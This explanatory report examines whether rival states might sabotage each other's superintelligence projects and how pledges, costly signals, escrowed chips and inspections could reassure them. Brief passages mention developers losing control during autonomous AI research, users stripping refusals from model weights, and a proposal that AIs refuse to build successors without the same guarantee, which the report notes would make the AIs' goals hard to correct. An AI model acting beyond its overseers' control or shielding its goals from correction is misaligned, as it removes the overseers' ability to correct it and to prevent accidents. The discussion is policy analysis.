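# Transparency and reassurance measures to reduce the risk of sabotage between rival AI projects

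## Why states might sabotage a rival's AI project, and what reassurance must change

Transparency and reassurance measures are steps that a state or company takes to make a rival less afraid of its artificial intelligence (AI) project, so that the rival has less reason to attack it. The model is arms control, in which states have declared weapons, let inspectors in and made promises about use. The discussion about AI centres on the United States and China, and on two levels of capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, while artificial superintelligence (ASI) means one that vastly exceeds them at nearly all tasks. Since 2025 analysts have debated whether a government that expects a rival to reach ASI would turn to preventive sabotage, meaning covert, cyber or physical action to disable the rival's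 project before it becomes a threat. They rely mostly on theory and nuclear history, so their conclusions are judgments about how leaders would probably behave.

### How the fear builds

A government that sees a rival approaching ASI may expect that rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and keep doing so. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, describes this as a military lead so large that even a nuclear arsenal would no longer protect the other side. Karl Mueller of the US think tank RAND, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists what enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: attacks that other states cannot defend against, a shield against nuclear strikes, explosive economic growth, and tools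 for manipulating an adversary's politics. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the pace of weapons development matters more than any particular weapon, because a state with exclusive use of superhuman AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them.

Such a gap would come from intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. Each generation of systems would design the next. If that sped research up enough, a lead of a few months could become a very large lead in capability, so a state might tolerate a rival's ordinary progress but panic at a recursion.

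Recursion could also cause the developer to lose control of its system, since there would be little human oversight while AI systems designed their successors. Other states could fear this whatever the developer's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even allies would have reason to worry, because an uncontrolled ASI would threaten them too.

Timing can also push a state toward sabotage, because a rival that reaches ASI could use it to defend its own project, and the chance to interfere may then be gone for good. Mueller says preventive war rests on a judgment that fighting now looks more promising than fighting later, and he cites Japan in 1941, where strategic desperation led the government into a disastrous war. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI could plausibly feel similarly desperate.

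Finally, the projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Training a leading model takes hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres that are too large and produce too much heat to be built underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in September 2025 that security at most AI laboratories was lax and that the supply chain for the best chips was fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time that a developer would rather spend competing.

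### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) built a theory of deterrence on these points, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Its core claim is that rivals will respond to any state's bid for sole dominance through AI with preventive sabotage, and that a state that knows this will hold back.

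The threatened responses escalate from espionage against the rival's project to covert sabotage that degrades training, then overt cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes, which Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes as aimed at computing and energy infrastructure. This range lets a worried state show growing alarm without starting with physical strikes. If the rival ignores the early steps and fortifies its project, it also reveals something about its plans.

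The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being hit first. Nuclear deterrence relies on threats to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM relies on threats to disable a project before anyone can use its product. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that because the threat is preventive, it works even if the victim cannot tell who sabotaged the project, and it doesn't require an arsenal that survives a first strike.

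MAIM also calls for considerable transparency. Its advocates want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, verify where advanced chips are, and use AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They also ask states to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But this openness is meant to keep each project visible and vulnerable, so that the threat of sabotage stays real, whereas reassurance is meant to give the rival less reason to carry out that threat. The same disclosure could serve either purpose, and a state asked to make it will wonder which one its rival intends.

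### Would states really do it?

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected within the month, and Mazarr later restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for acting. Under those conditions, a doctrine of standing threats would lead each side to scrutinise the other with near paranoia. They also doubted that the threat would stop anyone, because a state that halts its own project out of fear loses much the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well race.

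Wildeford and Delaney find that AI rivalry lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is unmistakable, while progress towards ASI is gradual, and no single step seems to justify an attack. They doubt that outsiders could judge a project's danger from what they see. Sabotage might also fail, since developers can rebuild a data centre or move training elsewhere. An attacker has to consider how the target might respond. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear reply to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

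David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more sympathetic to the idea of stopping dangerous projects. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that it assumes there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent what comes after. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, he also doubts that governments will have the foresight to act, and he warns that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone responds.

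On speed, they answer that most projections put the interval from recursion to ASI at months to years. On thresholds, they name recursion as the activity to deter and say that states can work with some vagueness elsewhere. Their example is that the United States has never defined precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid that way. The example helps their case less than it seems to, because if a vague nuclear threat protects the grid, it might protect data centres too. Wildeford and Delaney make a similar argument.

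Their stronger reply is that many of these dangers would exist without MAIM, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous in any race to ASI. That seems right, so reassurance deserves study even if MAIM is unworkable. A frightened government might still attempt sabotage.

In later RAND work, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) used a framework of the variables that shape preventive war and three scenarios to assess the risk. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but relatively higher for a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than for one trying to prevent a rival's monopoly. The second finding reverses the usual picture of a lagging state attacking the leader. If it holds, the state that is behind also needs ways to reassure the one in front.

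Mueller adds that China might have no interest in preventive action. Its leaders could let American companies reach AGI, steal or copy the results, and count on using the technology better, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon disputes the underlying fear, arguing that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-deployed nuclear forces, because no one could test such a complex operation and the defender has many countermeasures. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will.

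These arguments give stronger reason to think a large war would be foolish than to think all sabotage is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash assess war, and their estimate is little help in judging the likelihood of smaller attacks. Mueller expects small, deniable attacks to be harder to deter than big ones because they can look easy and safe to the attacker, though he notes that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. He and Mazarr both concede that leaders act on what they believe. Leaders who are convinced that a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage may attack even if that advantage is a fantasy.

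### Beliefs that a measure could change

It follows that a reassurance measure works, if it works, by changing a belief, and the dispute over MAIM turns on four of them.

A rival needs some view of what the project is building and how close it is to something dangerous. A company using AI to help its engineers may look much the same from outside as one handing its research over to AI altogether. A government that cannot tell how close the project is to something dangerous may decide to wait, or it may assume the worst because it expects no second chance.

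A rival also considers what the other state would do if its project succeeded. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States show restraint in how it uses new capabilities so that it does not appear bent on subjugating others. This restraint would mean a policy of not threatening rivals' survival, even if the United States gained the power to do so. Such a policy addresses the fear of domination but not the fear that the developer will lose control of its AI, because a well-intentioned government could still have an accident. Reassuring rivals about that risk would require evidence that the developer can supervise its systems.

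The last belief is about whether an attack would succeed. RAND and the advocates of MAIM give opposite advice here. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out whatever the transition brings without having to win a race. Mazarr's strategy also centres on resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that heavy fortification will signal a bid for dominance. Mueller accepts that a state cannot maximise both protection, to deter attack, and vulnerability, to reassure rivals. But he thinks some protection, such as redundancy and the ability to trace attacks, does not alarm rivals much.

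The leading state can also reassure rivals by claiming less. Mueller advises it not to oversell what AGI will do for its military power, but notes that companies seeking investment get more attention than the government and have every incentive to exaggerate.

### Five measures and three tests

The measures differ in what a state hands over and which belief they address. In the table, "compute" means the chips and processing work behind an AI system, and a "training run" is the long computation that produces a model.

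| Measure | What the rival receives | Belief it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of large training runs | Notice that a run is planned or under way, perhaps with its size and purpose | What the project is building, and how near it is |
| Declared compute | A report of chips, sites and computing work | How much the project could build |
| Observers at data centres | Checks on site, by visitors or resident inspectors | Whether the declarations are true |
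| Public pledges not to seek a decisive advantage | A statement of intent | What the state would do with success |
| Costly signals of restraint | An act that a state with hostile aims would find too expensive to copy | What the state would do with success |

None of these measures is meant to change the rival's estimate of whether an attack would work, but several do, so each has to pass three tests.

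Reassurance works only if a suspicious rival believes it. Hendrycks and Khoja say Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that ASI was for peaceful purposes only. Mueller is a little more hopeful, but warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences will seize on whatever fits their existing suspicions. They will judge a state by its actions when these differ from its words. This is why there is interest in costly signals, which are credible because a lying state would not want to send them.

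**It must not leak secrets.** Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in what they call a dead zone for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike and are deeply embedded in both economies, so an inspector would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for use to tell them apart. An inspector at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learns little about the host's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that the loss of secrets will always outweigh the benefit, but they are considering checks on the models themselves. Counting chips would reveal less, though it could verify only narrower claims.

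**Reassurance must not help the rival attack.** Mueller notes that openness about a technology may make a rival less hostile but more able to do harm. This trade-off between transparency and security is distinct from the loss of secrets. A leaked algorithm helps the rival catch up, which might even calm it, whereas knowing which site matters most, and when, helps it choose a target.

A measure can do well on one test because it does badly on another. A bare pledge reveals no secrets or targets, but it is the easiest measure in the table to fake. A resident observer is much harder to fool but sees a great deal, some of it useful to an attacker.

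Formal models can show under what conditions a pledge or disclosure should calm a rival, and experiments can test whether people believe such assurances. Arms-control history can show what wary states have accepted from one another and how they used it. Open observation can show how much a disclosure would add to what rivals already see, and technical studies can show whether a check is feasible without exposing too much. The conduct of companies and governments can show which of these measures anyone has been willing to adopt.

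## Models of pledges and costly signals of restraint

A government can promise not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage, but it would have to keep that promise after winning the advantage, when others could do little to punish a breach. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. They modeled it for ordinary wars long before anyone applied it to AI, and their models show how large a shift in power must be to make such a promise worthless.

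### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments ever choose it. In one of his models, a rising state and a declining state divide some benefit, such as territory, every year. In any year the declining state can go to war rather than accept the division, and the winner then sets the division permanently. Suppose the rising state will be much stronger next year. It would like to promise its rival a generous share forever, but next year it will be able to demand more, and no higher authority can hold it to the promise. The most it can offer is the whole of this year's benefit. If that does not make up for the declining state's smaller shares in later years, the declining state does better by fighting now, while it has a better chance of winning.

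Fearon points out that the declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later attack. Both governments know each other's strength and motives, and those motives never change, so more openness would not help prevent this war.

Repeated dealings don't make a promise credible when survival is at stake. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each prefer peace to a fair fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who expect to meet again can usually punish a cheat the next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't.

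Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the condition for preventive war a simple form. Let d be the share of the benefits that war would destroy, and let the shift be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

shift × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, a preventive attack is worthwhile only if the rising state's chance of victory would otherwise increase by more than 25 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent would leave room for a bargain, but a rise from 40 to 70 per cent would not. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift is big enough. That fits the low probability that Burdette and Demelash gave to a war over AGI. Preventive sabotage is much less destructive than war, so a smaller shift might justify it, although the model assumes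 that the fight settles the contest permanently and sabotage may only delay a project.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size, because Powell's general condition compares the shift in a single period with the savings from avoiding a fight. When power moves slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival as it goes and never has to promise more than it will later want to give. Whether bargaining could keep up with an intelligence recursion therefore depends partly on how fast the recursion would run, which is disputed. If superintelligence arrives through many small steps, as Mazarr expects, there is time for a series of modest deals. If a recursion takes one country from a small lead to dominance in a few months, there may be no deal that the leader could later be relied on to honour.

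### Telling trustworthy states from hostile ones

These models leave out doubt about motives. In practice, a rival does not know whether the other government is ambitious or content, and cannot find out by asking. Fearon shows that if an announcement costs nothing and changes nothing, a rational opponent should ignore it, because either kind of government would say whatever served it best. Such statements are called cheap talk. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning barely changed their minds.

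Costly signals are meant to overcome this scepticism. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) gives a numerical version of the model, in which two governments decide simultaneously whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. A benign government gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a partner that cooperates, while a hostile government gets 1 and 2 respectively. An exploited government loses 1, and both get 0 if neither cooperates. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by a factor that makes the stakes larger or smaller than in the second round.

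Suppose each government initially believes there is a one-in-four chance that the other is benign. With these payoffs, the first round reveals which governments are benign if its stakes are between half and all of the second round's. A benign government will then risk cooperating, while a hostile one prefers to take what it can immediately, so any government that cooperates must be benign. Smaller stakes give a hostile government reason to cooperate and wait for the larger second round, while larger ones make cooperation too risky for a benign government. If the initial trust is only one in ten, the first-round stakes must be between 20 and 25 per cent of the second round's. Kydd concludes optimistically that a suitable range exists however low the trust, but it becomes very narrow as trust falls.

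AI makes it hard to find a signal of restraint that a peaceful government would send and an aggressive one would not. A decisive strategic advantage would be worth far more to an aggressive government than anything it could seize beforehand, so it gives up almost nothing by comparison if it behaves well now. Yoder and Haynes cite later models, some of them their own, in which reassurance is possible even while power is shifting. Their laboratory test of Kydd's model found smaller effects than the model predicts.

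Signals that distinguish hostile rivals from peaceful ones can bring a fight closer by exposing the hostile ones. Powell describes how the British government grew surer of Hitler's aims after he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and concluded that it could not accommodate him.

### Four kinds of cost

A signal's credibility depends partly on what makes it costly and when the state bears the cost. Fearon (1997) distinguished signals that tie a government's hands from signals that sink costs. Quek (2021) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that this distinction combines two separate questions, whether the state bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. Combining the possible answers gives four kinds of cost.

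| Cost | When the state pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The yearly expense of running a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the state can recover some of it | Bomb shelters, which reduce losses if war comes |

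Real signals usually combine these kinds of cost. Slantchev argues that military moves both sink costs and tie hands, and Quek notes that building a base abroad is a sunk cost while maintaining it is an instalment cost. Instalments can also have a commitment problem, because a government may stop paying them. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs were the only kind that made a signal more credible even when the cost was low.

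The examples in the table all concern threats, where a state wants others to believe that it will fight. A state that wants to reassure others has to arrange costs that it will bear only if it acts aggressively.

### Applying the costs to AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals through a policy of restraint. Such a policy rules out using an AI-enabled advantage to threaten another country's survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They leave aside other ways to reassure rivals, such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities or not building superintelligence.

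Their proposals concern the government, although companies build the most capable systems. They reply that the government could buy those systems or become more closely involved with the companies, and that rivals may assume a close link whether or not one exists. For instance, Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, though a private company had made it.

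Patell and Guest see two special obstacles for any American signal, one of which they call the power shift problem. A signal has to affect a government that has already won, and a sum that looks enormous today might look trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Washington's behavior now, when other states can still push back, may also be a poor guide to how it would behave when they can't.

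Their other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Signalling models usually assume that a government stays either restrained or aggressive, but elections bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may want different things once they are close to dominance. A rival that believes the current president is sincere can therefore still fear the next one.

The appendices set out four versions of a game between State A, which is on course for a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival, State B. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses a signal of size m, and B then decides whether to attack. An attack lowers each side's payoff by c and stops A from gaining the advantage. If B does not attack, A gains the advantage for certain and chooses whether to use it against B. Using it is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained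 one, and leaves B worse off than a war would. If A does not use it, both sides stay as they were.

Sunk costs fail in this game because the money has gone by the time A has to choose, so it cannot affect the choice. An aggressive state also has more reason to pay. Suppose that trampling is worth 100 to an aggressive state and war costs either state 50. A restrained state would spend up to 50 to avoid the war, while an aggressive state would spend up to 150, because it would also gain the chance to trample. An aggressive state would therefore match any sum that a restrained state was willing to spend. Patell and Guest find that instalment costs have the same defect.

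Tying hands can work because the penalty falls only on a state that breaks its word. Both types of A make the pledge, and B refrains from attacking, if and only if the penalty is at least V. B learns nothing about A's motives in this outcome but doesn't need to, since even an aggressive A would lose by trampling.

Getting the aggressive state to reveal itself takes much more. The penalty must be at least V plus the cost of war, and the state must also think that leaving its advantage unused would be at least as bad as fighting now, perhaps because B would then build powerful AI of its own. In that case the aggressive state refuses to pledge, and B attacks it.

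A reducible cost works under the same condition, so anything A hands over as security must be worth at least V. Breaking the pledge would then bring a material loss, whereas the usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation, which Patell and Guest expect to be too small. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seems to gain. Foreign governments normally punish one another over years of later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer care. Patell and Guest still expect some penalty, because the United States could prosper by out-innovating everyone and would be giving up its good name to rule as a tyrant.

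The last appendix adds type shift, the possibility that a restrained A later turns aggressive. If p is the chance of this, c is the cost of war, and L is B's loss from being trampled, then B holds back only if p is no more than c/L. With a war cost of 50 and a loss of 1,000, that is 5 per cent. Patell and Guest present this as a way the tying-hands result can fail. Within the game, though, a penalty larger than V would also restrain a government that turned aggressive later. Type shift causes problems when the penalty is too small, or when power makes domination worth more to A than expected.

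### Foreclosure guarantees

Because a penalty would have to be so large, Patell and Guest also consider removing the option of trampling. They call a step a foreclosure guarantee if it makes trampling very difficult or impossible later, whatever the government then wants. The United States might build AI that lacks the relevant abilities, such as designing devastating new weapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them, even when its operator asks. A rival that was sure of either would have no reason to fear American intentions.

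Current methods cannot guarantee either. AI systems tend to gain dangerous abilities as they become more generally capable, so developers would have to suppress those abilities deliberately. Users also regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply remove its refusals.

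Verification is even harder, because a rival would have to be convinced that the systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. That might require tracking most of the computing power in the country.

Even a perfectly obedient AI might help with ordinary research that later turns out to have military uses, so a ban strict enough to reassure a rival could also block useful science. An AI that refuses to help conquer anyone might also help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. They warn that this would make the systems' goals hard to correct, and the ability to correct them is a basic safeguard against accidents. Such a guarantee might reduce a rival's fear of conquest but give it more reason to fear losing control of AI.

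### Steps the United States could take soon

Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be. They begin with diplomacy. Private assurances are cheap talk, but regular meetings give a rival repeated evidence of whether American aims are changing, and let American officials see whether their assurances are having any effect.

Patell and Guest would also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already endorsed the principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Training makes an AI more likely to follow its specification but doesn't ensure it. Patell and Guest think that even a clause that officials could easily circumvent would have some value as a signal. They suggest that the government could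 make the clause more awkward to remove by requiring a public process for changes, auditing any removal, and limiting who may use a version without it. These obstacles would be easy to overcome, so they could reassure a rival about a mildly tempted government but not a determined one.

Changes to American institutions could also help. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting sovereignty, although that record may not be visible abroad. Congress or the Defense Department could tighten oversight of special access programmes, the most secret class of weapons projects, where new AI weapons would probably sit. At present the defense secretary can waive normal reporting and inform only a few members of Congress. But a rival could take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are close, and might be more alarmed than reassured.

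Reforming war powers would make it harder for a president to launch a sudden attack alone. The US Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal declaration of war, but presidents have ordered air strikes without seeking its approval, in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A law requiring the president to consult Congress first would give opponents of an attack a chance to object, and would make it more politically damaging for a president to go ahead anyway. Patell and Guest show that such a law could easily fail to cover an AI-enabled attack. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert action, which the president can keep from most of Congress, would need separate rules.

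These measures all rely on American institutions to restrain the American government. That may look weak to a rival, especially one whose own government faces few such limits. All of the laws could also be repealed. They would add some cost to breaking a pledge, but probably not a cost near V.

### Escrow, defensive weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals try to make the cost large enough. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. This puts the game's reducible cost into practice. Money is a poor choice, because a patient aggressor could wait to get it back and then attack. They prefer computing power. The United States would house many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy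 them. Because the United States could keep using the chips, they could stay there indefinitely.

Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and losing an amount that American politicians could accept might matter little to a country transformed by AI. A state able to overpower its rivals might also take the chips back. Patell and Guest partly answer this by suggesting that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the United States would have to strike both the rival and the escrow site at once. But the rival might well doubt that the host would defy the most powerful country in the world during an attack.

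Active shields are weapons built so that they can be used only in defence, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler's writing in the 1980s. A shield might fire only after detecting an attack, or switch itself off when it enters another country's airspace. Shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and the rival knew that the United States could not remove the limits or build ordinary weapons in secret. The sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides, since an aggressor would want its own shields to detect a false attack. Each government would push for trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. Rules about location may be the better place to start because they are easier to check than rules about who attacked first.

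Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by disabling something the attacker values, for example by cutting the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. A false alarm could be disastrous, but if the system had an override, a dominant state might use it.

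Patell and Guest concede that these mechanisms are far outside normal security policy and the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. They propose the mechanisms for a future in which the danger of preventive war looks much greater.

### How much reassurance is enough

A simple rule shows what a pledge has to achieve. If an attack is sure to work, a rival should attack when

P(advantage) × P(abuse) × loss > cost of attack

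P(advantage) is the chance that the project will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and P(abuse) is the chance that the owner would then use it against the rival. Suppose the rival puts these at 0.3 and 0.4, and expects to lose 1,000 if the advantage is used against it and 50 if it attacks the project. Its expected loss from not attacking is 0.3 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 120, so it attacks. If some measure lowers its estimate of P(abuse) to 0.15, that loss falls to 45 and the rival holds back, even though it still thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a dominant owner would abuse its advantage.

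A pledge backed only by reputation may not achieve even this. Suppose breaking the pledge would damage the government's reputation by 20, but trampling would gain it 100. The government would gain 80 overall by breaking the pledge, and the rival can work this out in advance. The pledge therefore doesn't change P(abuse) for a government with those ambitions.

But a rival is usually unsure how ambitious the other government is. Suppose the P(abuse) of 0.4 consists of a 0.15 chance that the government would gain 100 from trampling and a 0.25 chance that it would gain only 15. A penalty of 20 would deter only the second kind of government, but that lowers P(abuse) to 0.15, and the rival no longer attacks. A pledge too weak to restrain the most ambitious government might therefore still prevent a war. The game in the appendices can't show this because it has only one kind of aggressive state.

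Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust a rival not to use ASI against them. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They accept that complete reassurance is probably impossible if a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But a rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington wants to dominate others. In that case, making the rival somewhat less afraid may be enough. If the rival also expects to catch up eventually, the restraint only has to last until then.

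The rule partly supports both sides. When P(advantage) is 1, it reduces to the condition in Patell and Guest's last appendix, and the rival will tolerate only a 5 per cent chance of abuse. Few governments would trust an adversary that much, so Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about a rival that already expects ASI. When P(advantage) is 0.3, the rival will tolerate almost 17 per cent, and a mixture of pledges and institutional limits might conceivably reduce the chance of abuse to that level. Hendrycks and Khoja also think wary states would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. A rival could use both these checks, which mainly affect P(advantage) by showing how far a project has got, and Patell and Guest's measures, which affect P(abuse).

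The reply has limits. In the same example, if covert sabotage would cost the rival only 10, it would tolerate a P(abuse) of little more than 3 per cent, so partial reassurance is much better at preventing wars than at preventing small, deniable attacks. Nor does it reduce the risk of accidents. If there is a further 10 per cent chance that the leading state would lose control of its AI and do the same damage, the expected loss rises from 45 to 75 and the rival attacks after all. Reassurance is unnecessary, however, if an attack has only a 40 per cent chance of working, because it would then save the original, unreassured rival 48 on average, which is less than the attack costs.

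Timing may be the biggest difficulty for pledges. In the example, with P(abuse) at 0.15, the rival does not attack when P(advantage) is 0.3, but it does at 0.34, when the expected loss is 51. As a project gets closer to success, a pledge that was good enough a year earlier will stop being good enough, and the government would need to have a stronger measure ready, such as chips in escrow or a limit on its systems that others can check.

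## Models of disclosure that calms a rival or helps it attack

Other states can check whether a government is keeping to a limit on AI only if it lets them inspect, and what they see may help them attack. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the rising state grows stronger whatever anyone does, as a country might through economic growth, and openness makes no difference. Debs and Monteiro (2014) reached a more hopeful result in *Known Unknowns* by modeling shifts in power that come from military investments, which governments choose to make. They point out that most large, rapid shifts come from such investments. If a rival can see an investment perfectly, it can threaten a preventive war, and the threat deters the investment and keeps the peace. If the rival might miss it, a government has reason to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack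 without conclusive evidence.

AI development involves both discrete decisions and gradual progress. Someone has to decide to start an intelligence recursion, so a rival that could see the preparations could try to deter it. Gradual progress by thousands of researchers is more like economic growth, and even a rival that watched it closely would have no single decision to deter.

### How much a monitor has to see

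Governments often refuse inspectors, though a government with nothing to hide should welcome them if visibility keeps the peace. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Arming wastes wealth, as war does, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to arm less. The standard explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by giving the other side enough access.

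In their model, one state may arm and the other watches it. In each period the watcher either takes costly action, such as war or an arms build-up, or offers a division of whatever the two states dispute. The state that might arm decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in new arms. An investment costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the other state is open to monitoring. Under an agreement, the watcher makes generous offers in return for restraint and stops making them if it catches the other state cheating.

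Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the largest reward the watcher can give, which equals what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheat would be if it succeeded than if it were caught. The term in square brackets is the chance that cheating comes to light in a given period, either because the new weapon is ready or because the watcher spots the attempt.

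Suppose S is 30, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret attempt has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding each period, the monitor needs at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting it. If the attempt's chance of success is one in five, the monitor needs at least 54 per cent. The faster a secret project could succeed, the better the monitoring has to be. This is a problem for AI, where a recursion might take only months.

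Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough information without any help from the observed state. Otherwise that state has to cooperate by admitting inspectors, allowing overflights or reporting on itself. Monitoring must then also meet a security requirement: it must not reveal so much that the watching state would do better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. For example, inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

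### When no agreement is possible

An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to satisfy the watcher, but not so much that it endangers the other side. If the watcher needs a 54 per cent chance of detecting an attempt, and checks become dangerous only when they are intrusive enough to detect 80 per cent of attempts, any level between the two will work. If checks become dangerous at 40 per cent, no level will work, even if both governments sincerely want an agreement, because any check that satisfied the watcher would also tempt it to attack.

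Coe and Vaynman find that when monitoring reveals cheating and nothing else, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. This holds even if a state could quickly build a decisive weapon and the monitoring is imperfect. The watcher would be no worse off militarily than without the agreement, and both sides would save money while it lasted. On this account, states hide the investments that lead to war in Debs and Monteiro's model because they cannot trust a monitor not to misuse what it learns.

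How much inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying depends on what the agreement limits and what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, with a ban on building weapons from it. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Building the weapon is quick, small-scale work that could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them and would see much else there. Inspectors also learn less that is new in a state with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites.

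Large training runs look more like fissile material production because they need big buildings full of chips, and private companies own most of those buildings in the United States. But the companies' secrets are what a rival would most like to have, and a run for a commercial model can look much like a run for a military one. Vaynman and Volpe later judged that AI lies in a dead zone for arms control, which in effect means that no level of monitoring would reassure a rival without exposing too much to it. That is plausible for an agreement about what a model is for, but checking an agreement about how much computing a run uses would be less intrusive.

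A footnote in Coe and Vaynman's article suggests another way round the problem. Between the world wars, governments could not limit armoured forces without telling military vehicles from civilian ones. They could have banned all mechanised vehicles, which would have made cheating easy to spot but badly damaged their economies. Similarly, a cap on the size of training runs would mean inspectors did not have to ask what a run was for, but everyone would lose the civilian benefits of the largest models.

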